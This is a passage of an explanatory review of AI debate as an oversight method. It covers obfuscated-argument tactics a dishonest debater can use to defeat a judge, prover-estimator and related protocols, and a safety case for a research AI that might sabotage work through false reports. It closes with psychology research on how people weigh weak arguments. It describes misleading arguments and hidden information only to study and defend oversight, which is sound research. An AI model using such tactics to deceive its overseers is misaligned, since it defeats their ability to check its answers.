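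Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show that such an argument is easy to build. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each assertion in a similar way with a new uncertain statement. That gives four statements, one of them false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024. Every inference in the finished argument is valid, and each statement has only about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

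In ordinary language the method is looser. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, makes sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and repeats. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this tactic worked for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty of other ways to confuse matters.

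A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it. For example, a computer can quickly show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has publicly found its factors. A dishonest debater could say that it is prime, pick some number X, and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but might have to factor the number to say which. Irving and colleagues' game of counting primes avoids this difficulty only because they let Bob know the correct count for every range.

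Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in that proof is informative even though failing to find a factor isn't. Physics questions are harder to handle, because an expert's confidence may come from having solved many similar problems, and a judge without that experience can't check the resulting intuition. To convince the judge, the expert may have to construct a long argument that looks nothing like the reasoning that led to the answer.

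### Why "there is a flaw somewhere" is not enough

Letting the honest debater win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose a critic insists that a 1,000-step argument contains a mistake but can't find it, and the judge checks 20 steps. If the argument is sound, all 20 will be fine. If it is obfuscated and has one flawed step, all 20 will still be fine 98% of the time. A judge who believes the critic in this situation will reject every long, sound argument, while a judge who believes the defender will accept nearly every obfuscated one.

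The honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Two that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument expanded. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask of a person.

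In the comments on the post, one person suggested that the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater may have only a feeling that one approach to a physics problem is messy and another is clean, which is hard to defend in a debate. Someone else suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. This works if the arguments are short enough to write out, and it resembles how the researchers would expect to run debates in practice.

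That is much weaker than the theory's original result. With unlimited computing power, debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think that judges can trust only conclusions in MA. Each of these has a proof short enough to write down in full, which a judge can then check, possibly using some random choices.

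They conclude that judges can trust a long argument if it is small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only when many steps are false. Researchers have pursued both possibilities in later protocols.

### Assuming that every bad argument has a refutation

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, makes a more optimistic assumption in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He assumes that for every bad argument, there is an explanation of what is wrong with it that would convince a human judge. A refutation can itself be a bad argument, and then it has a refutation too. Demski doesn't claim that the assumption is clearly true, but he asks what it would even mean for an argument to be bad in a way that can't be described.

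An obfuscated argument can satisfy this assumption and still win. "Step 614 is false" may be an excellent refutation that the judge could confirm in a minute, but it doesn't help if nobody can find step 614. Debaters must therefore also be able to find refutations, which is where the human debates failed.

Demski pairs the assumption with a new scoring rule. After each turn, the judge decides whether the latest contribution refutes the previous one. An AI gains 1 point for a convincing refutation, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns nothing. In his example, somebody has found $100. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon move to a flat where pets aren't allowed, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious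 to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes, leaving both at −1.

The penalty is twice the reward so that debaters will concede honestly. If a debater has run out of good replies and the opponent will refute a bluff with probability q, the bluff is worth 1 − 2q on average, so conceding is better whenever q is above one half. With a penalty of only 1, the bluff would be worth 1 − q, which is never negative, and a losing debater would keep arguing in the hope of having the last word.

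Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, objected in the comments that the same calculation can lead an honest debater to concede. Suppose the first debater lies, and would probably answer an honest refutation with a convincing bluff. The second debater then expects to lose more than they gain by refuting the lie, so they concede and it goes unchallenged. Under ordinary zero-sum scoring, they would at least have tried to refute it. Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has some convincing reply, then no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

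Demski largely accepted this. He conceded that his scoring had the advantage he claimed only under strange assumptions, and that debate seems bound to fail under those assumptions anyway. He still thought that training might favour honest refutations if they are easier to find.

He had also discussed an argument by Vojtěch Kovařík, co-author of the feature-debate paper, for keeping the debaters' interests fully opposed. Suppose pointing out a fatal flaw raises a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but may keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. Demski's scoring doesn't penalise confusion, but it lets debaters protect themselves by staying silent. It suits obfuscated arguments especially poorly, because an honest debater who can't find the false step does best to concede.

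### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses arguments small enough to check. In its protocol, the debaters write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. No false step can then be left in an unexpanded part, and an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation. The human may need to judge only a single step.

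The debaters must do the extra work, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. An AI system could easily handle a thousand steps. But if each claim rests on ten others and the argument is nine levels deep, there are a billion steps at the lowest level. The original debate game was attractive because the debaters could follow one branch of such an argument and ignore the rest.

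### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers and three co-authors designed prover-estimator debate to keep that advantage without requiring anyone to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how probable each subclaim is, but never has to say which one is wrong.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. The organisers draw an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
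2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for working out the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The organisers draw truth values for the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and apply the rule. If his new probabilities imply a different probability for the main claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains on average, provided that she called the direction correctly. If she called it wrongly, she loses.
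5. Alice picks the subclaim to examine next, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's probability in the direction she called.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a constant factor ρ from one stage to the next, so the human's verdict counts most.

One example is the claim that a medicine lowers blood pressure, which everyone agrees to accept if at least two of three trials were sound and found the effect. For a debate with one round of splitting, ρ can be 1.5, so the human's verdict has a weight of 1, the consistency check in step 4 a weight of 2/3, and the opening reward a weight of 4/9. The table gives Alice's average rewards in four cases.

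| Situation | Opening | Consistency check | Human verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true and all three trials are sound. Both debaters are honest. | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| The claim is true. Bob gives it 20%, and says that the trials are either all sound (20%) or all unsound. | 0.09 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The claim is true. Bob gives it 20% but then admits that all three trials are sound. | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
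| The claim is false but Alice says it is true. Two trials are unsound and neither debater knows which. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, Bob lies about a true claim. If he keeps lying, the human's verdict on a trial exposes him. If he switches to the truth halfway, his numbers become inconsistent. Either way, Alice gets more than the 0.44 she would have got if Bob had been honest.

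The last row is a small obfuscated argument. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and each trial a one-in-three chance of being sound, and adds that exactly one is sound. These numbers are consistent, and since Alice doesn't know which trial is sound either, she can't gain on average by sending any of them to the human. She would have earned 0.44 by admitting that the claim was false. In the 1,000-step argument, Bob would give each step a 99.9% chance of being true while maintaining that exactly one is false. He isn't at a disadvantage for not knowing which one, because Alice doesn't know either.

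### What the proofs establish

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two main results. The first applies when an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in some breakdown of the claim, and that breakdown meets a stability condition. She can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. In the example, this is 1/1.5², or about 0.44.

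The second result is about an Alice who may be dishonest. Whatever strategy she uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average earnings to

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by doing more work. This holds even if she uses unstable or obfuscated breakdowns. Bob's work exceeds Alice's by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. For three subclaims that is 512, and for ten it is about a billion, so Alice has to split claims into a few parts at a time.

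The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. It builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers. The paper acknowledges that nobody could run this procedure, so training would have to find an equally good strategy from the debate rewards alone. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

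If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. But this theorem requires that she can answer the subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that the breakdowns are stable on all but the same fraction. With ρ = 4, five rounds (d = 5) and ε = 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on only about one question in 400,000. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm such a low failure rate for questions people can't answer themselves.

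An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, the three co-authors outside the original team, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Stability means that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the main claim. More precisely, a breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the example, each trial fails with probability at most ε, so the expected number of failures is at most 3ε. Overturning the conclusion takes at least two failures, so its probability of being overturned is at most 1.5ε.

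Arguments that look alike can have very different values of ρ. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it. If 66 support it, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one wrong paper is enough, so ρ is 50. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half doesn't lower ρ, because each split has a ρ of 2 and these multiply to 1,024 over ten rounds.

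An honest Alice with a sound but delicate argument may therefore lose. Bob can doubt each of her 1,000 steps very slightly, and these doubts add up to serious doubt about the conclusion, although the human would find almost nothing wrong with any single estimate. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't separate true arguments of this kind from false ones. Alice needs only one stable breakdown of a claim, but some true claims may not have one that she can find.

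How much this matters depends on which questions people want to settle. The paper defends the condition on the grounds that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being right. For example, if one bad study would ruin a drug's reputation, that reputation isn't well supported. This defence is convincing for much of empirical science but not for mathematics, where long chains of reasoning are normal. For mathematical subclaims, the paper suggests having debaters write proofs that software can check. Many practical claims fall between empirical science and mathematics. The claim that a program never fails depends on every part of the program working, and the honest physics arguments in the 2020 debates were also long chains in which one error could matter.

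*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same condition in a simpler protocol, where Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim at least 1/ρ of the time. For example, if she says that two-thirds of the papers support her but fewer than half do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she relies on. By picking at random from the papers she relies on, Bob exposes her at least a quarter of the time, without needing an opinion about any particular paper.

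These chances multiply over the rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Each run needs at most one human judgement, whereas checking everything at the bottom of an argument with 99 subclaims per claim would take about 9.5 billion judgements. For the 1,000-step chain, though, Bob again has to check steps at random, and the paper's lower bound on human judgements means that cleverer rules wouldn't help much either. This closely matches what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020.

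The second debater may be unnecessary. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains that Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses interactive proofs, in which a judge questions a single system. Their method works if, again, the argument can survive a few errors, meaning that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. It also works if the human answers have a particular algebraic structure.

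### How much the judge has to read

The judge's time may also be a bottleneck. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

The judge needs to read very few bits. Suppose Alice carries out a computation as a circuit of simple logical operations and writes down the result of each one. Bob names one operation where her result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, then the result and the two inputs there. For a circuit with s operations, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, no protocol can use fewer than log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit question.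 Letting the judge make random choices saves at most a few bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a logarithmic number of bits are essentially the same as those debate can settle efficiently. They take this as strong theoretical support for debate as a method of oversight. The result answers the worry that a judge would have to read everything to resist a flood of weak arguments. The judge could reject a false 1,000-step argument by reading about 13 bits, at least if each step is a simple logical operation.

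But the judge can read so little because Bob always knows where the mistake is, since the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In an obfuscated argument he doesn't know, so he can't point the judge to anything useful to read. The paper lists as open problems whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models behave this way at all.

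### What a safety case would still need

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 safety case sketch, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, helps show how much such theorems could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Its argument rests on four claims: that training has made the system good at the debate game, that a system good at the game is mostly honest, that it will stay honest while in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

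Protocol theorems mainly support the claim that good play implies honesty. They don't show that training has reached good play, and it may not have if the model avoids trying strategies that would improve it. They also don't cover what happens after training ends, which the sketch would address by continuing to train the system while the company uses it. Any remaining errors also have to be harmless. A guarantee that 95% of answers are correct may be enough for research where people repeat the important experiments, but not where one false answer could cause a disaster.

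*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also mentions that the people who give the final verdicts may make systematic errors, and that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work, but suggests giving the two debaters different jobs, with one proposing and defending a solution while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. Experimenters could also have both models read an argument step by step and compare the probabilities they give to each step. These probabilities would have to be fairly accurate for Bob's role to work, and a model that knows an argument is wrong somewhere may still be badly calibrated about where the error is.

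## How people weigh several arguments at once

Prover-estimator debate and similar protocols are designed to leave the human a single narrow claim to judge. In simpler debates, like those of Michael and colleagues, the judge reads several arguments from each side and must reach one verdict. Whether a weak argument helps or hurts its side then depends on how the judge combines it with the others.

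### Four combining rules

A judge could score each argument from 0 to 10 for how much it supports its conclusion, then score each side by the sum, average, maximum or minimum of its arguments' scores.

Three critics say the same program is broken. Ana points out only an integer overflow. Ben points out the overflow, a missing check for empty lists and confusing variable names. Cora misses the overflow and makes four middling complaints.

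| Critic | Scores | Sum | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 9, 6, 3 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Cora | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rule ranks the critics differently. Cora ranks first by sum and last by average. Ana and Ben tie by maximum, but Ben ranks below Cora by minimum because of one remark about variable names.

If Ana added Ben's two extra points to her own, the sum of her scores would double, the average would fall by a third, the maximum would stay the same and the minimum would fall by two-thirds. An extra argument lowers the average whenever it scores below the existing average.

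Probability theory recommends judging how much each argument should change the odds, without counting the same evidence twice, and none of the four quite does this. When the arguments are independent, each one multiplies the odds by some factor, which is the same as adding the logarithm of that factor to the log odds. By this standard, a small but genuine reason should help a little, but people often react differently.

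### Extra reasons that make a case worse

*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which a modest addition made a good package look worse. For example, people rated a scholarship that paid $1,750 for tuition as more generous than one that also paid $15 for books. People who were designing the scholarship expected the $15 to help. Presenters add up the value of the parts, while their audience does something more like averaging them.

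The parts of a package, such as a scholarship, may seem to belong together in a way that separate arguments don't, so Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, tested real public campaigns. Some smokers read a US government list of ten reasons to quit, which included better-smelling clothes, while others read only the two most serious reasons. On a seven-point scale, inclination to quit averaged 3.90 after ten reasons and 5.36 after two. Students' intention to vote was likewise 5.54 after ten reasons and 6.25 after the best three. An advertisement for the University of Michigan convinced people slightly more with one reason (4.48) than with ten (4.01), although more than four in five of the Michigan students asked to design it would have printed all ten.

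The evidence from these studies is weaker than it looks. The smoking comparison rests on 34 smokers, and all its main differences are significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The results also don't fit a literal average. When respondents rated the seriousness of each smoking reason separately, the two strong ones scored 6.61 and the other eight 5.79, for an average of 5.95 across all ten. Smokers who read the full list gave a combined seriousness-and-risk rating of only 4.80. In the Michigan study, the drop was much smaller than averaging the separate ratings would suggest. The questions weren't identical, so an exact match would be surprising, but "people average" is at best a loose description of how these readers weighed the arguments.

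In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) found that adding weak arguments to a strong one can raise or lower support for a proposal. In one experiment, a local politician argued for renovating a cultural centre. His strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut pollution, and his weak ones concerned a window, some lighting and broken tiles. Support on a five-point scale was 3.88 with the strong argument alone and 4.22 with all four. In the other experiment, the strong argument for a new railway line was that it would save passengers half an hour, and the weak ones were that it would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. Adding the weak arguments lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47. Obermaier and Koch think the weak arguments about the cultural centre weren't weak enough, since readers had rated them closer to the strong one. Their later experiments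 support this explanation, because adding moderately strong arguments increased persuasion and adding weak ones reduced it.

A single averaging rule can produce both results if readers include their starting opinion in the average. Suppose a reader starts at 0 and hears an argument worth 8, for an average of 4. Three more arguments worth 6 each raise the average to 5.2, while three worth 2 each lower it to 2.8. On this account, an extra argument helps if it scores above the reader's current opinion, even if it is weaker than every earlier argument. Several equally good arguments also persuade more than one does. So evidence that more arguments persuade better doesn't by itself refute averaging. For example, the Institute for Public Relations' *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions* summarises work by Ecker and colleagues in which adding counterarguments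 further reduced belief in a false claim, as long as they were relevant.

Readers can also change how they combine arguments. Schulz, in *Does less persuade more?*, gave 279 people either one strong argument or the same argument with four weak ones, and used instructions and layout to encourage different ways of reading. The weak arguments generally reduced persuasion, but they made no difference when the presentation drew attention to the strongest argument. The source is only a conference abstract, but it suggests that people don't always average arguments.

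### Information that has no bearing at all

The dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981, is an older finding about details that are irrelevant rather than mildly helpful. People expect good grades when they hear that a student studies 30 hours a week, but they may expect lower grades if they also hear the student's favourite colour.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the extra details make the person seem a worse example of the type. Someone who studies 30 hours a week may seem more like a typical hard worker if they also collect stamps than if they race motorcycles, so an irrelevant detail that fits the type could strengthen a prediction. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the ordinary conversational rule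 that people don't mention things without a reason. A listener who follows this rule will look for meaning in the favourite colour.

Both explanations could apply to a judge in a debate, who has good reason to assume that a debater with limited turns is saying something relevant. The test closest to this setting in this line of work is *Dilution in legal decision making* (1998), where irrelevant information about character affected people's judgements in a criminal case.

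### Weak evidence with nothing stronger beside it

A weak argument can also lower belief in its conclusion when it is the only one offered. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman called this the weak evidence effect in a 2011 paper. According to a summary by their university, people found a prediction less likely after reading weak evidence for it than after reading no evidence (Brown University, 2011).

The forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces one of their questions, which asked how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buying such a car gave lower estimates than people who hadn't, although a separate group rated the tax credit as evidence in favour. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a similar question about whether Republicans would win the House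 of Representatives in 2010, where the weak evidence was a newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate in Colorado.

A commenter on that post pointed out that this may be less irrational than it looks, because people should also ask why somebody chose to report the evidence. If a $250 credit is the best evidence an advocate of electric cars can offer, the prospects for electric cars are probably poor.

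*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this explanation with a game that resembles a small debate. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from the judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant may reveal one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, and then played the judge.

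Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. The average exceeds 5 inches only if the other four sticks average more than 4.75. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant picked a stick at random, the chance of this is about 58%. If the contestant showed the longest stick, none of the others is longer than 6 inches, and the chance falls to about 4%. The same true and mildly favourable evidence should therefore slightly raise the belief of a judge who assumes a random pick, and reduce to almost nothing the belief of a judge who assumes the contestant showed the longest stick.

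Two-thirds of participants expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. For them, a weak stick moved belief away from the side it supported, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The rest stayed at 50.1. Even the first group reacted far less than the calculation would justify for someone certain of being shown the longest stick. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to hold these expectations, so some other difference between the groups might explain part of the result.

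This is a good reason to distrust a side whose *best* argument is weak, but a much poorer reason to mark down a side that adds a weak argument to a strong one. For example, a contestant who shows a 9-inch stick and then a 6-inch stick may have no other 9-inch sticks, but the judge has still seen the first one.

### Readers who care and readers who don't

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had students read arguments for making everyone at their university pass a comprehensive exam. Each student read three or nine arguments, which were either strong or specious. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A specious one was that requiring only graduate students to take the exam was like racial discrimination. Some students believed the exam would start the following year, and others believed it would start in ten years.

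Catapano writes in *15 reasons you should read this article!* that students with no personal stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were good or bad. Students who might have to take the exam found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones. Weaver, Hock and Garcia add that the students with no stake found nine specious arguments more persuasive than three strong ones.

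Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain the uninvolved students' reaction as a rule of thumb that a long message is probably well supported. Noticing that the arguments are bad takes careful reading. Petty and Cacioppo's own account, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, compares the two kinds of reader to students taking an exam. One knows the material and thinks about each answer, while the other guesses from superficial clues, such as "a" seldom being correct. They note that the diligent student can still get the answer wrong.

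This gives two opposite predictions for oversight. If judges read attentively, adding weak arguments should hurt a side, and training on the judges' verdicts should teach debaters to leave them out. Adding them should help if judges skim, and training should then teach debaters to pad their case. Length might also make an attentive judge skim, in which case a debater could gain by making a transcript too long to read properly.

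There is less evidence for this pattern than its fame suggests. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that involved readers changed their minds more after six arguments than after two, but the number made no difference to uninvolved readers. That fits the idea that involved readers pay attention to content, but not the idea that uninvolved readers count arguments. A follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, let subjects vote on their own final-exam questions to make sure they cared. It compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant main effects. According to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a project that began in June 2026, the 1984 study "has hardly been replicated". The researchers plan two exact replications and two approximate ones by 2029.

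One of the top-ten studies also separated careful readers from others by whether they enjoy thinking hard. Among people who do, intention to exercise was 4.99 after three strong reasons and 3.66 after the full list of ten. Among people who don't, it was 4.21 after three and 4.62 after ten, but that difference could be due to chance. Both results are in the predicted direction, though the sample was only 54 people.

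More recent experiments suggest that one reader can have both reactions at once. Catapano, with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, showed 369 people an Instagram post with three or nine arguments for a brand of coffee. The longer post made its writer seem more expert, which helped, and more biased, which hurt. Readers of the longer post liked the brand slightly more but were no keener to try it. In a similar experiment, ten positive restaurant reviews by one person did no better than a single review. *Fifteen reasons you should read this paper*, the paper on this work, adds that giving many arguments can clearly help or clearly hurt, depending on whether readers care more about a source's expertise or its wish to persuade them.

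But suspicion doesn't always lower the final opinion. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and Lai showed 60 people text messages that gave either four reasons or none for an ordinary action. Readers inferred from the needless reasons that the writer expected disapproval. Yet they didn't predict that the recipient would think worse of the action, apparently because the reasons offset the bad impression.

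### Do people average, or just pounce?

Much the same dispute took place in a forum discussion, *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*. The opening post quotes Ronny, who claims that people judge a position by the average reasonableness of the arguments for it, when they should take the sum or the maximum. Fifty acceptable arguments would, on his account, impress people less than a single very good one. He worried that a mass campaign about AI risk would produce many bad arguments, which could make its opponents look more reasonable. He then revised his claim, saying that people probably judge a position by its weakest argument, or by its strongest if they like the speaker.

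One participant recognised this from conversations about how soon advanced AI will arrive. They would list their reasons, usually starting with the most important, and as soon as they said something dubious, people would discuss only that. They often felt they would have been more persuasive if they had stopped after two reasons.

Somebody else proposed that people add arguments but stop listening once the running total becomes too implausible. Order would then matter, which it doesn't under any of the four simple rules. People may never consider a good argument that follows an absurd one, but a weak argument at the end should do no harm. The conversations about AI are poor evidence for this theory, because the speaker gave the strongest reasons first and still put people off.

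Another reply was that people may be persuaded overall but still comment on the sketchiest point, because they have something to say about it, while "I basically agree with your best arguments" seems to add nothing. The participant who had lost those conversations accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought that people's overall conclusions had suffered too. In the experiments, readers gave private ratings and had nobody to argue with, so nitpicking alone can't explain why ratings fell when weak reasons were added to strong ones.

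Ronny also explained why averaging can be sensible. A really bad argument suggests that the speaker judges arguments poorly or is willing to use faulty ones, so the speaker's best argument may have a flaw the listener missed.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of speakers are careful and half careless. A complicated argument is correct 90% of the time if the speaker is careful and 50% of the time if the speaker is careless. Careful speakers add a silly point 10% of the time, and careless ones 60%. A listener who can't check the complicated argument should think it 78% likely to be correct if the speaker added no silly point, and 56% likely if the speaker added one. The silly point lowers the listener's confidence by 22 percentage points, even though it has no logical connection to the main argument.

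A weak argument can be a sign that the speaker is careless or dishonest, but this matters only when the listener has to trust the speaker. If a critic presents an input that makes a program crash, the judge can run the program, and the critic's foolish remarks about variable names don't matter. This reasoning also doesn't apply when a health agency lists better-smelling clothes as a reason to quit smoking. The benefit is minor but real, and mentioning it is no sign of carelessness or dishonesty, so readers who were less inclined to quit after seeing it were probably making a mistake.

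### How much of this applies to debate

A debate judge already knows that both sides are trying to win, so further evidence that a debater is trying to persuade should count for little. If the debaters are copies of the same model, a silly argument is also weak evidence that one is generally more careless than the other. It may, however, be evidence that the side that made it has run out of better arguments.

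The judge also compares two cases, while most of the readers in these studies saw only one. Weaver and Garcia found, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, that people averaged when they saw a package by itself and added when they saw two side by side. Adding a job at a small credit union to a CV that listed Goldman Sachs made the CV look worse alone, but better next to another CV. Debate judges may therefore be more inclined to add than the top-ten studies suggest. Catapano describes a mock-jury study that fits this, in which the prosecution and the defence each gave one, four or seven arguments, and each side did better when it gave more. If judges do add, weak arguments could help a side even when the judge is paying attention.

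The opponent can also draw the judge's attention to a side's weak arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's structured debates, the opponent chose which claim to dispute, so a side could lose on its weakest claim. This is close to a minimum rule, however the judge would otherwise weigh the arguments. In a looser format, a weak argument might still be worth making to use up the opponent's turns, like the stalling objections in feature debate.

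Much of this research also uses "strong" in a different sense. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* argues that Petty and Cacioppo's materials mixed up how well an argument supports its conclusion with how attractive its promised consequences are. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two separately and found that more desirable consequences made a text more persuasive. Obermaier and Koch chose their strong arguments for desirability too. A train journey that is half an hour shorter is more attractive than a quieter one, but an argument promising the first is no better as evidence of what the new line would do. A judge deciding whether a program works has no such benefits to compare.

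Finally, most of these experiments measured attitudes and intentions, which have no correct answer. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on accuracy, so they had more reason to read carefully than an unpaid student answering an email survey. A more direct test would take debates on questions with known answers, delete the weak arguments from one side's speeches, and measure how far the judges' probabilities move and whether they move towards the correct answer.

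## Scoring a side by its strongest argument

Adding a weak argument can hurt a good case if the judge reads attentively, and help a bad one if the judge skims. A judge might therefore do better to ignore weak arguments. Under the maximum rule, which scores a side by its best argument, Ben's smaller complaints about the program would not affect his score.

Steelmanning applies a similar idea to each argument separately. The judge or an assistant restates an argument in its strongest form before assessing it, so that clumsy wording doesn't decide the debate. When several critics examine one answer, the judge could score it by the most serious criticism anyone finds. An answer with fifty complaints about its style would then rank above an answer with one fatal error. This rule is clearly right for the claim that a program handles every input, because one failing input refutes the claim however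 many others work.

### Ten weak arguments against one strong one

Suppose a judge starts at even odds. One side has a single argument that multiplies the odds in its favour by 20, and the other has ten that each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5. Under the maximum rule, the side with the single argument wins. But if the ten arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the judge should favour their side by nearly 3 to 1, and eight such arguments would be enough to put it ahead.

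If all ten rest on the same premise, however, the last nine add almost nothing once the judge has heard the first. Together they are worth only about 1.5, and the judge should favour the strong argument by about 13 to 1. The maximum rule gives the right result here, though it fails when the arguments are independent. Both cases contain the same eleven scores, so no rule that uses only those scores can get both right. The judge also has to know how much the arguments overlap. The same problem affects a commenter's proposal, in the discussion of *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, to score a side by a weighted mixture of its maximum, sum and mean.

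Overlap between arguments was central to an older forum dispute. In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, Sinick (2013) says he used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question, as his training in mathematics had taught him. His conclusions kept changing as new evidence came in, and he noticed that people who did better on such questions relied on many independent weak arguments.

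His main example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a person's expected earnings. He gives six arguments:

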